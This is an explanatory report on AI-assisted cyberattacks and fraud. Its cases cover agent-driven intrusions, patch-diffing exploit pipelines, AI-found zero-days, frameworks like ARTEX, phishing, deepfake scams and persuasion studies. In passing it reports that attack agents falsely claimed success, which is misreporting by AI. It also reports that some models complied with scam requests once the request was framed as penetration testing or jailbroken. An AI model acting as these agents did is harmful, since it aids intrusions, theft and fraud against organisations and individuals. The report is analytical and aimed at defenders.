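Another affiliate broke into a company that supplies software over the internet and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The intruder also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which keep a user signed in without asking for the password again. The tokens covered the Microsoft cloud environments of more than 40 companies. Copying the tokens took about 34 hours, and agents did nearly all of the work. Security on the customers' own machines could not protect data that the supplier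 held for them.

In another break-in, the attacker started with one stolen developer token and gained full administrative control of the victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours. Staff who read security alerts the next morning would have been too late to prevent this. Cancelling the stolen token might not have removed the intruder, because the affiliates created new keys and forged login sessions to keep access after a victim changed its passwords.

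The operators often gave their agents only a general goal, such as retrieving data with a particular stolen password, and left them to work out the details. Anthropic says that very often the operator may not have understood the network the agents were stealing data from.

People kept control of the business side, including what to do with the stolen data. After taking more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, the operators posted it on a public website to press for a ransom. They also claimed they could control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but Anthropic does not confirm this. One attacker claimed to have earned bug bounties (rewards that companies pay for reports of security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies it had broken into and extorted.

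### One activist: GTG-50029

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The activist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 tracked targets. Anthropic describes this as the work of one person but does not explain how it ruled out helpers, and the heading of its case study uses the plural "hacktivists". The campaign ran for a month on AI access keys stolen from other people.

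The activist's scaffold divided the work among sub-agents. Some examined a website before and after logging in, some reviewed its code, and others checked findings from different AI models. Comparing models could catch some of the false findings that had slowed GTG-1002, though Anthropic does not say how well it worked.

The most unusual way in was a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's websites. It let the activist create an administrator account without a valid password. The activist used Claude to write the exploit and build a test environment for it, then got into at least four sites. Anthropic states elsewhere in its report that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. This is consistent with the WordPress attack if "technique" means the general type of attack, but no site owner could have installed a fix for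 an undocumented flaw.

Other victims had left more ordinary openings. A platform for managing political campaigns had exposed a search function to the internet, and the activist set agents to query it repeatedly. The agents copied about 140,000 records, which included users' political opinions. On another site, the activist hid a small program among the font files to keep a way back in, and tampered with the backups, so restoring the site from them would have infected it again. At a media outlet, a planted script profiled thousands of visitors' browsers while the activist looked for the editorial staff's login sessions.

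The stolen databases totalled an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes and included lists of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from minors. The activist then built fafsearch, a search engine for exposing individuals. It combined the stolen material with tens of millions of rows from older leaks, including national health identifiers, and matched records by details such as phone numbers. Visitors to its dark-web pages could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement. Linking a leaked phone number to a record of political donations can help a stranger harass a particular donor, even though the number may do little harm by itself.

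The activist chose the political targets, directed the agents towards promising openings and decided to publish the results, but otherwise gave the agents a good deal of freedom. Anthropic counts this campaign and GTG-50014 among the operations in which agents attacked several victims at once for hours or days with minimal human input. The Russian group supervised its agents more closely than the activist did.

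### A report from a Spanish victim

On 14 September 2026, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, described a company's report of a breach allegedly carried out by an AI agent, the first such notification the agency had received. According to *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, a post by the AEPD's deputy director, Francisco Pérez Bes, the agent looked for weaknesses in generic files and then logged in correctly. It then searched the application for flaws by itself and found one that let it alter personal data and open invoices.

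It is unclear from this sequence where the login came from. The agent may have found a password in the files, much as frkoo's system found secrets in apps, or a person may have supplied one. If a person did, the agent would have contributed considerably less. The other weakness, a flaw in the application, is as familiar as a stolen password.

Infobae's *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos analiza un posible ataque ejecutado* (2026) adds that a person chose the target and started the agent. If the company's account is right, the search inside the application counts as an autonomous stage. Too little is known to say whether anyone intervened elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Spanish data watchdog publicises first AI agent-linked data breach report*, a Reuters story, describes human intervention as limited and notes that the agency did not name the victim or the language model. Nobody has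 said publicly whether the attacker was a criminal, an activist or a state.

The case is useful mainly because the information came from a victim rather than a company that sells AI models, but the evidence is thin. European law generally gives organisations 72 hours to report a breach, so a first notification can arrive before anyone has investigated properly. In Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026), Pérez Bes cautions that the agency still has to analyse the notification and that one case cannot establish a statistical trend. Infobae points out that this was not necessarily the first AI-assisted attack in Spain.

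Pérez Bes nevertheless wants organisations to explicitly include attacks assisted or executed by AI in their risk assessments. He argues that procedures designed for manual intrusions may be inadequate when an agent examines several systems at once and changes its approach quickly. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre, which Help Net Security also cites, believes attackers already use offensive AI in live campaigns.

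### Does skill still identify the attacker?

Investigators have long associated sophisticated attacks with states and crude ones with amateurs or petty criminals, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Anthropic now argues that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an attack, and that attackers differ mainly in what they want.

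Sophistication can become a poor clue that a state is behind an intrusion, even while states get better at attacking, because a clue's value depends on how often each kind of attacker leaves it. To use invented numbers, suppose that states carry out 10 of every 100 serious intrusions. If 5 of those 10 are sophisticated, but only 1 of the other 90 is, then a sophisticated intrusion has a 5 in 6 chance (83%) of coming from a state. If AI raises the numbers to 8 of the 10 and 24 of the 90, the chance falls to 8 in 32 (25%).

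Anthropic's cases suggest that lone attackers and people with little experience can now carry out sophisticated attacks. In one case, an activist exploited an undocumented flaw and built several custom tools, which would once have suggested a team. In another, two members of GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group, were undergraduates. But Anthropic selected its most notable cases, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common such attackers are. If capable lone attackers are still rare, a sophisticated intrusion is still some evidence that a state was involved.

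Sophistication also includes how attackers choose their victims, how long they stay and what they do with the data. The three cases look less alike in these respects than in the attackers' ability to write exploits and tools.

| | GTG-20006 (state) | GTG-50014 (criminals) | GTG-50029 (activist) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main interest | Military, diplomatic and drone-industry information | Data to sell or hold for ransom | People connected with a political movement |
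| Pace | Months of espionage | Often hours or days per break-in | About a month on stolen keys |
| Use of the data | Private analysis and further targeting | Sale, extortion, public leaks | Leak site and public search engine |
| Attempts to hide | Relay servers, malware disguised as cloud software | Mixed; frkoo exposed a server address and several access tokens | Traffic mixed with that of the stolen keys' owners |

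States still put a great deal of effort into secret infrastructure. Microsoft's *SOHO router compromise leads to DNS hijacking and adversary-in-the-middle attacks* describes how Forest Blizzard, a group linked to the Russian military, takes over poorly secured routers in homes and small offices and attacks other targets from behind them. Microsoft also reports that the Storm-2945 operators had a control panel that could rotate their relay servers and send the new addresses to every infected computer. Frkoo was careless by comparison. But the activist also hid well, and the Russian group ran much of its operation through Claude, where Anthropic could observe it. Good concealment is therefore only moderate evidence that a state is behind an attack.

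The cases are easier to tell apart by how patient the attackers are. Microsoft says that Midnight Blizzard rarely changes its objectives and pursues them through long-running espionage. A spy usually loses access once the victim notices, whereas an extortionist has to contact the victim to get paid and an activist has to publish to have any effect. AI doesn't change these incentives, but it may make patience easier, since a scheduled job can collect data for months without anyone's attention.

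The choice of targets is probably the strongest clue to who is behind an attack. Anthropic relied on it for GTG-20006, along with the operator's language and methods. Microsoft based its attribution on similar victims and technical overlaps with earlier Midnight Blizzard operations. Neither company argued that the attackers' skill showed they must be a state. Methods still helped identify the group, because a habit or a distinctive tool can point to a particular attacker even if it takes little skill.

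An attack's targets can also mislead investigators about who is behind it. iTnews' *Russia-linked "Midnight Blizzard" group hijacks hotel wi-fi with CaptiveCrunch* compares Microsoft's findings with those of the security firm ReliaQuest, which investigated related hotel attacks. ReliaQuest saw traffic from companies in finance, law, health care, energy and retail, which suggested an interest in business travellers generally. It also thought the methods resembled those of Forest Blizzard, whereas Microsoft linked them to Midnight Blizzard, which belongs to a different Russian service. The identity records from North Africa are also ambiguous, because a criminal could have sold them.

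Most of these clues also appear late. In the first hour, a defender may see only a valid login, some scanning and a few commands, which any of the attackers described here could have produced. The intruder's aims become clearer once data has left the network, a ransom note arrives or names appear on a website. A defender who waits to find out whether the intruder works for a state before responding may lose the few hours in which a response would help.

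## How quickly can AI turn a software flaw into an attack?

Attackers without a stolen password often get in through a software flaw. If the software's maker doesn't know about the flaw, security specialists call it a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it. Once the maker discloses the flaw, usually with a patch to fix it, it becomes an n-day. An n-day stays useful to attackers while some organisations have not installed the patch. AI agents can now do much of the work of exploiting n-days. There is less evidence that AI also finds zero-days for attackers.

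### How a patch gives away the flaw

A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so anyone who compares the old and new versions can see where the flaw was. Suppose a program for booking meeting rooms has a page where administrators reset passwords, and a patch adds a check that the visitor is an administrator. An attacker who notices the new check learns that anyone can reset passwords on servers still running the old version. The attacker then only has to write an exploit, a program that reliably takes advantage of the flaw.

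Real updates are harder to read because the fix may sit among hundreds of unrelated changes, and makers often describe a flaw vaguely to avoid helping attackers. Finding the change that matters and building a working exploit from it used to take a specialist days or weeks. A language model can read all the changes, guess which one fixes the flaw, write an exploit, try it on a test copy and correct it after each failure. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* reports that attackers increasingly use models and agents to automate this work, which it calls differential patch analysis.

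The effect on defenders is a matter of subtraction:

days of exposure = day the organisation installs the patch − day attackers have a working exploit.

Suppose the maker publishes a patch on day 0, attackers have an exploit on day 4, and an organisation installs the patch on day 14. The organisation is exposed for ten days. If an agent produces the exploit in four hours, the exposure grows to almost 14 days. The relative increase is greater for an organisation that patches by day 3, which goes from no exposure to this exploit to nearly three days.

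### PaperCut: under four hours to the first victim

PaperCut makes software that schools, universities and companies use to manage printers. On 27 August 2026 it warned that attackers were breaking into its customers' servers. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers* (2026), the attackers combined two zero-days to get past the login and run their own code, then installed ordinary remote-access programs so they could return. Nobody has published evidence that these first attackers used AI.

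PaperCut released patches on 28 August and a stronger set later that day. Meanwhile, researchers at the security firm watchTowr found several ways around the fixes. Of the roughly 2,500 PaperCut installations that the security firm Huntress tracks, 47% ran versions too old for any of the patches, so their owners had to upgrade the whole program.

A new campaign began on 31 August, four days after PaperCut's first warning. The operator probably speaks Russian. The security firm GreyNoise found that the agents ran on Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for programming work, but used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek (summarised in Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026)). According to the Russian-language magazine Xakep's *Хакер использовал сотни ИИ-агентов для атак на PaperCut* (2026), AI helped the attacker study the patched and unpatched versions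 of PaperCut. The attacker also set up a private test network with a vulnerable copy and collected targets from a search engine for internet-connected machines.

The attacker started with an empty workspace and was running code on a real victim's server less than four hours later. Two hours after that, the attacker had domain administrator rights in a victim's network, giving control over its Windows accounts and computers. These times don't measure how long it took to get from patch to exploit. The patches had been public for about three days, and the security firm Rapid7 had published a technical description of the flaws, so the agents may have had more to work from than the patch itself.

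Hundreds of agents then worked through the target list. At their fastest, they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise counted at least 440 compromised servers at 395 organisations in 48 countries. About half the victims were in education, which GreyNoise attributes to PaperCut's customer base.

The agents were much less successful after the break-in. They collected passwords or other credentials from 280 victims and took secrets stored in the operating system or the domain from 147. They got domain administrator rights at only 12 organisations (3%), which took them between 5 and 144 minutes. Most victims could therefore still contain the damage after the agents broke into the first server, provided they also replaced the stolen credentials.

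The operator had told the agents to avoid 28 countries, most of them in the former Soviet region, but GreyNoise found victims in several of those countries, including Russia and Kazakhstan. The operator still made the larger decisions. Clubic's *Assisté par des centaines d’agents IA* notes that nothing further happened for days in several of the compromised networks because the operator had not intervened. The mass break-ins look like an autonomous stage of an AI-executed attack. GreyNoise does not know why the operator wanted the access, but thinks it may have been for sale to other criminals.

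### What ran without a person in the exploit_agent case

While the PaperCut operator attacked one product, the exploit_agent framework, which Google described on 16 November 2026, monitors many popular web applications and starts work whenever one of them gets a security fix. Google found the framework on a staging server (a machine where attackers prepare tools and store what they steal) that its operator had left open to the internet.

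The framework connected several agents to commercial models and to locally run models that no AI company could monitor. The server also held scripts for mapping a victim's internal network, guessing passwords and installing webshells, which are small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely. Another script removed webshells left by rival attackers.

A configuration file contained comments in Russian. According to Help Net Security, one comment described the language model keys as being for "auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)". The word "pilot" suggests that the operator was still testing the system. Data from victims pointed to an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not name a group or government, and the language of a comment is weak evidence of who was responsible. Google also did not give the number of victims, according to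 NDTV.

No person took part in the steps from reading a fix to running the exploit. The scripts for the later steps show what the operator could do inside a network, but not that agents decided when to use them.

Google's claim of a first, quoted by NDTV, covered only the discovery and exploitation of flaws, which come before lateral movement and theft. Some headlines claimed more. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) described an attack that AI ran from start to finish with no human involved, and the title of TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* made a similar claim. Google encouraged this broader reading, since its report also announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived".

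About two weeks earlier, Google's own researcher Rohit Nambiar had said there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. The two statements are compatible if Nambiar meant whole attacks. "End to end" better describes the JADEPUFFER case, in which an agent did continue operating inside the victim's systems.

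### Searching for flaws that nobody has reported

Attackers cannot find a zero-day by comparing software before and after a patch, because no patch exists yet. Installing patches promptly doesn't protect against a zero-day until someone discovers the attacks and the maker issues a fix. An attacker who regularly finds zero-days is therefore more dangerous to an organisation that patches promptly than an attacker who waits for patches.

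GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking espionage group with two undergraduate members, set up a continuous search for software flaws. Anthropic places the group's operators in Changsha, in Hunan province, and counts roughly fifty organisations among the group's targets. The group concentrated on network and security appliances, such as firewalls, which control or inspect an organisation's traffic. A flaw in one of these devices can let an intruder take control of equipment meant to protect the network.

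The group's agents searched for flaws in a loop. They loaded an appliance's built-in software into a decompiler, a tool that turns a finished program back into something like readable code. They looked for suspicious passages, using the group's store of knowledge about earlier flaws, and formed a guess about each possible flaw. They then wrote an exploit, tested it on a laboratory copy of the product and revised it until it worked. Successful exploits went into a private collection. The research continued while the group's members were away, so people's working hours no longer limited it.

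One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. That count comes from the attackers' own process, and some of the flaws may not be real, since models often report flaws that don't exist. Anthropic does not say how many the group confirmed. In separate research, the group studied a major intrusion-detection product and confirmed several previously unknown flaws in its own laboratory. Another of its workflows tried to exploit the same kinds of appliances at government organisations in several countries. Anthropic does not say whether any of those attempts used a new flaw.

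Criminals may have reached the same point a little earlier. On 11 May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Well-known criminal groups had together planned a mass attack on a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web page. Their exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, such as a code sent to a phone, but they would still have needed valid passwords.

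Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it, though it did not think the model was its own Gemini. It based this conclusion on the exploit's code, which contained teaching-style explanations, tidy help menus and a severity score on the standard CVSS scale. Google called the score hallucinated, and the flaw almost certainly had no official score because nobody had reported it.

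The style of the code is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model for the code. The kind of flaw is some evidence that a model also found it. The developer had written in an exception that contradicted the program's own rule about two-factor authentication. Common testing tools look mainly for crashes and similar faults, and tend to miss such contradictions. Language models are better at noticing them because they can follow what the developer was trying to do. An experienced human reviewer can also notice them, so it is less certain that a model found the flaw than that a model wrote the script.

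The attack may never have taken place. Google informed the tool's maker and thinks its discovery may have prevented the exploit's use. The criminals' mistakes in implementing the exploit probably also hindered its use, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

The same Google report describes how APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to a model to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. This gave the group a larger stock of reliable exploits than it could practically have managed by hand. Such a stock can be as useful as a zero-day against organisations that patch slowly.

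### Attack frameworks that anyone can download

Many attackers now download a scaffold instead of building one. ARTEX, PentAGI, CAIRN and CyberStrikeAI are open-source scaffolds that can run penetration tests with a team of agents. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, an operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective in ordinary language. ARTEX divides the objective into smaller tasks and assigns them to specialised agents, which use existing security tools and choose their next steps based on the results. The operator can follow the work on a dashboard and intervene.

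A developer who goes by Autumn-27 published ARTEX in July 2026 and withdrew it on 8 October because people were abusing it. Copies still circulate, along with a commercial version called ARTEX PRO. The framework has no model of its own and connects to whichever one the operator chooses. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash models, which showed no observable guardrails when the user described the work as penetration testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*.

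According to the FBI's alert of 13 November, attackers using ARTEX went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours in some intrusions. The framework is particularly good at exploiting neglected systems, such as supplier portals, the servers behind mobile apps, and old services that nobody has retired. It also lets people with little expertise attack several organisations at once.

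Both spies and thieves are known to have used ARTEX. In October, a group aligned with the Chinese state used it after breaking into ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service that many IT companies rely on. The FBI's count of more than 2,250 customer environments covers attempted sign-ins, NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* reports, although Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the breach "enabled access" to them. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that Huntress identified at least 162 compromised environments. In South Korea, a Chinese-speaking attacker used ARTEX with Claude Code agents against three large banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. In a separate case, South Korean police arrested seven suspects over the theft, mostly with ARTEX, of about 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations.

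A Chinese espionage group that the security firm CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used a single ARTEX controller against more than 200 organisations within 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders were active inside nine organisations. It told reporters that about 140 had been compromised, but that figure includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) describes transcripts in which a person gave the agents orders in Chinese, labelled "human instruction". This was an AI-executed attack, with one operator supervising many intrusions.

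Confirmed use of the other frameworks is less extensive. Google saw attackers use CAIRN and PentAGI in activity aimed at an American aerospace organisation and at organisations across Asia, according to Otto. From late August to early October, one attacker used a modified version of PentAGI to look for weaknesses at Asian organisations. CyberStrikeAI was found on an attacker's exposed server, where it had divided an operation among 44 agents. The agents had checked at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan, and written a report on each in the same format. TrendAI, the security firm that analysed the server, said the work "still consists of looking for unlocked doors" (The Hacker News, *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets*, 2026).

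### Speed at the cost of stealth

Google says that these frameworks currently "trade stealth for velocity". They try many things in quick succession and leave recognisable traces in network traffic and code, whereas a careful human intruder may wait between steps and imitate the habits of the staff. Google's researchers recorded one ARTEX sequence that generated 27 events in 23 seconds, according to iTnews. No administrator works like that, so such a burst can reveal the intruder.

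Detecting a burst of commands helps only if the defender can react in time. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a person at a keyboard typically issued up to 40 commands an hour, whereas the ARTEX framework could exceed 1,500. If a security team takes 20 minutes to read an alert, a human intruder will have issued about 13 commands in that time and ARTEX about 500. Vapor Panda's operator also told the agents to find Windows machines that lacked CrowdStrike's monitoring software, where their activity was less likely to be noticed. Google expects such frameworks to become stealthier.

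The extent of such attacks is hard to measure. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 1,465 machines with an ARTEX console open to the public. About 650 sat in two blocks of identically configured hosting, which leaves some 815 that look like separate installations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*. The count may include consoles run by authorised testers, who also use ARTEX, and it leaves out any consoles behind firewalls.

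Researchers at the security firm Check Point examined the databases of ten misconfigured ARTEX installations. They found large attacks that needed little human input and cost a few hundred dollars. But the agents still failed and falsely claimed success, the same fault that slowed GTG-1002 a year earlier.

### Is AI behind the rise in exploited flaws?

Google's counts of exploited zero-days have risen, and several other events from the same months look like the work of AI. The evidence varies a good deal from case to case.

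| Observation | Figure | Evidence that attackers used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days exploited in 2025 | 8 a month on average | None in the count itself |
| Zero-days exploited in 2026 | About 11 a month | None in the count itself; the rise is consistent with AI |
| Zero-days exploited in August 2026 | 22 | None in the count itself; the peak is consistent with AI |
| First PaperCut attacks, August 2026 | 2 zero-days | None published |
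| PaperCut campaign from 31 August 2026 | 395 organisations | Strong: GreyNoise identified the scaffold and the maker of the model |
| False PHP exploits, October 2026 | Hundreds | Probable; nobody has traced them all to a model |

TechRadar says only that the attacker in the PaperCut campaign "likely" used AI to build and test exploits. GreyNoise's account is much more specific. It also includes the API key the attacker used to compile the target list, which suggests that GreyNoise's researchers saw some of the attacker's own records.

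August's 22 zero-days are nearly three times the 2025 monthly average, but nobody has published a breakdown of how attackers found them. The GTG-10007 case and the May exploit make it plausible that AI contributed to the rise. However, August is only one month, and a single campaign can add more than one flaw to the total, as the first PaperCut attackers showed by using two together. Defenders may also have become better at noticing zero-day attacks.

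Google also found that the number of disclosed flaws and the number of exploits both nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Defenders' use of AI may explain part of this, since Google and others now have agents that look for flaws to fix. More fixes make software safer for everyone who installs them, but they also give attackers more patches to compare, so an organisation that patches slowly may end up worse off.

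Exploits that don't work also take up defenders' time. On 21 October the makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, patched two flaws. Within days, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online. Most did not work, and Google thinks AI probably generated them. Security teams still had to check them, because any of them might have worked. To use invented numbers, a team that takes 15 minutes to test each of 300 files spends 75 working hours on them, in the same days when it should be installing the patch.

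## How are individual people deceived with the help of AI?

An attacker without a stolen password or a working exploit can still trick someone into providing access, which is known as social engineering. Its most common form is phishing by email or text message. Language models can write these messages, and other AI systems can imitate a person's voice or face. AI also helps people pose as job applicants. Several experiments have tested how convincing AI can be, but there is much less evidence of how much money or access criminals gain from it.

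### Personalised phishing

Ordinary phishing sends the same message to thousands of people. Spear phishing uses facts about one person, which makes the message more believable but used to take a lot of work. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that did this work automatically and was tested on volunteers.

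The tool started with the university and field of work that each volunteer had given at sign-up. An agent searched the web, usually read two to five pages, such as a personal website or a social media profile, and wrote a summary of the person's projects, interests and colleagues. A language model then wrote an email around these facts, and the tool sent it. Each email contained a link unique to its recipient, so the tool could record who clicked and use the results to improve later emails. The links led to a survey instead of the fake login page that a criminal would use.

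The 101 volunteers came from university campuses and mailing lists. They expected marketing emails and did not know that the researchers would imitate phishing. Each received one of four kinds of email, chosen at random. Of those who received an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked, compared with 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct before sending.

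The AI and the experts had different tasks, so their results don't show that the AI wrote as well as the experts. The experts wrote one general invitation to join a research project and sent it to their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate email for each person. The groups were also small, with about 25 people in each, so the margin of error around 54% is roughly 20 percentage points either way. The personalised emails clearly did better than ordinary phishing, but the experiment is not enough to rank the three better methods.

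The saving in labour is more certain. The automated process cost about four cents per email, whereas the researchers needed about 34 minutes to research and write one by hand. For 1,000 targets, that is $40 compared with about 560 hours of work. The tool's research was accurate and useful for 88% of the volunteers and described the wrong person for only 4%. Real attackers have automated much of this work too, as Anthropic found in GTG-20006's phishing.

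In a follow-up study, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Twelve people (11%) clicked on a link. This doesn't mean that older people are harder to fool than students, because the volunteers knew they were taking part in a study about emails, and the sample email in the study offered free coffee and used no personal information except the recipient's name. No group received emails written by people, so the result also doesn't show whether AI made the emails more effective.

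The two researchers also asked six models to write scam messages aimed at older people. Claude and GPT-5 complied least often. Each of the other four complied with at least 70% of the requests in at least one of the four request styles tested. A fraudster needs only one model that complies. Training a model to refuse is hard because a good phishing email can read exactly like a legitimate one.

Personal details seem to make AI-written phishing emails more convincing. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people rated AI emails based on public social media posts as more realistic and less suspicious than ordinary phishing emails. Seven of the ten most suspicious AI emails were weakly personalised, compared with only two of the ten least suspicious. But these ratings came from people who had been asked to judge emails. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a survey that varies the amount of workplace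 detail in AI-written phishing, warns that choosing "open the link" in a questionnaire is not the same as clicking. People may be less careful when clearing an inbox between meetings than when filling in a survey.

Defenders can use the same models. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen emails are too few to rule out a high rate of false alarms. A filter that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in ten would be unusable in an office, but it would still have a 15% chance of flagging none of the 18.

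### Cloned voices and faces

To clone a voice, an attacker needs a recording of it, perhaps from a conference talk or a podcast. A model extracts the voice's distinctive features and then produces new speech in that voice, either from typed text or by converting the attacker's own speech. A model can also put the impersonated person's face on someone in front of a camera, or change the lip movements in an existing video to match new words. The attacker usually messages the victim first, then uses a voice or video call to overcome doubts.

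In early 2024, fraudsters used AI to deceive an employee of the British engineering company Arup in Hong Kong. The employee received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, and suspected phishing. The employee then joined a video call with what appeared to be the financial officer and several colleagues, all of whom were fakes. The employee made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million, or about $25 million, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from existing recordings. The fake colleagues mostly gave instructions, so the fraudsters did not need a system that could hold a natural conversation.

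In March 2025, fraudsters used a similar method against the finance director of a multinational company in Singapore. According to Singapore's police, someone posing as the chief financial officer contacted the director on WhatsApp and arranged a video call with a fake chief executive. The director transferred about $499,000 but became suspicious when the fraudsters asked for another $1.4 million. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered the money.

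In both cases, the main public evidence is police statements, which give few details about the AI systems the fraudsters used but describe more clearly how the deception worked. The Arup employee had doubts, but a video call controlled by the fraudsters seemed to confirm the request. Phoning the financial officer on a number already in the company's directory would probably have exposed the fraud, however good the video was.

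### Invented applicants and recruiters

North Koreans have worked remotely for foreign technology companies under false identities for years. The FBI estimates that these jobs earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year for the country's weapons programmes. In August 2025 Anthropic described how some of these workers used Claude.

The workers began by inventing a person with a degree, a career history and a portfolio of past projects. Claude then adapted the CV to each job, wrote cover letters, helped with practice interviews and gave answers during coding tests. Once hired, the workers used Claude to write code, respond to colleagues' comments on it and understand office messages. Anthropic thinks each worker can now probably hold several jobs at once.

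Most of the AI use had little to do with the false identity. About 61% was programming the visible parts of websites and apps, 26% was general programming, 3% was work on servers and 10% was interview preparation. Anthropic estimates that about 80% of the use was consistent with someone already in a job. Much of this would look like any other programmer's work, and Anthropic found the accounts with the help of public reporting and private tips.

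Anthropic also concludes that the workers could not write code or communicate professionally without Claude. This conclusion is harder to establish, because Anthropic could see what the workers asked Claude to do but not what they could have done alone, and competent programmers ask for help too. The sample questions it published, including one about the meaning of an emoticon, are simulated.

The scheme has continued since. In November 2025 the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas from five people who had helped North Korean workers in schemes that affected more than 136 American companies. Some of the helpers kept the employers' laptops in their own homes so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. A month later, Amazon said it had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024. Neither figure shows how many of the workers or applicants used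 AI.

North Korean attackers also pose as the employer. In a campaign called Contagious Interview, they offer software developers a job and send them a coding test that contains hidden malware. A developer who runs the test on a work computer may let the attackers into their current employer's network. Outside researchers have counted more than 140 victims. The group created four Claude accounts in October 2024, but Anthropic banned two of them before they sent any prompts, and the group abandoned the others. The case shows that the group wanted to use Claude, but not that Claude helped it.

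### From persuasion to fraud

A fraudster often has to keep a conversation going after the first message. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI and skilled people persuade others in conversation. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic.

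| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift achieved by the humans (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters | About 8 more hours, using a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
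| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. A fraudster's agent posing as a colleague would face similar limits, because a long reply in under a second would give it away, but it could still hold thousands of conversations at once.

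In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the effect on donations had disappeared, and most of the effect on opinions faded too. This fading would not help many fraud victims, because they could transfer money before it happened.

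The most important finding for fraud is that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up. But none of the participants faced an actual fraud. They had agreed to talk to a stranger, they were supporting a real charity, and they could lose at most £1. Hackenburg and colleagues measured only how well AI persuades once a conversation has started. A fraudster also has to get the victim's attention, pose convincingly as someone else and often get a large payment past a bank's checks.

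*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) comes closer to a real scam because it studies romance-baiting, in which a fraudster builds an emotional relationship with the victim before asking for money. Criminal gangs in scam compounds force trafficked workers to run many of these conversations. In the experiment, 22 people exchanged messages with a human and an AI agent, believing that both were human. They trusted the agent more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human. The difference is only about six people, and agreeing to a request in a study is a much smaller step than handing over savings. Still, the result suggests that an agent could do the part of the scam that now needs the most labour.

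### Losses from AI-related fraud

The FBI's annual report on 2025 was the first to count AI-related fraud separately from other online crime. The FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). PPC Land gives the totals for all online crime as 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion. AI therefore featured in about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses.

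The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, roughly twice the overall average. This doesn't mean that AI doubles what a fraudster can steal, because investment scams, which tend to involve large losses, made up $632 million of the AI-related total, as iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports.

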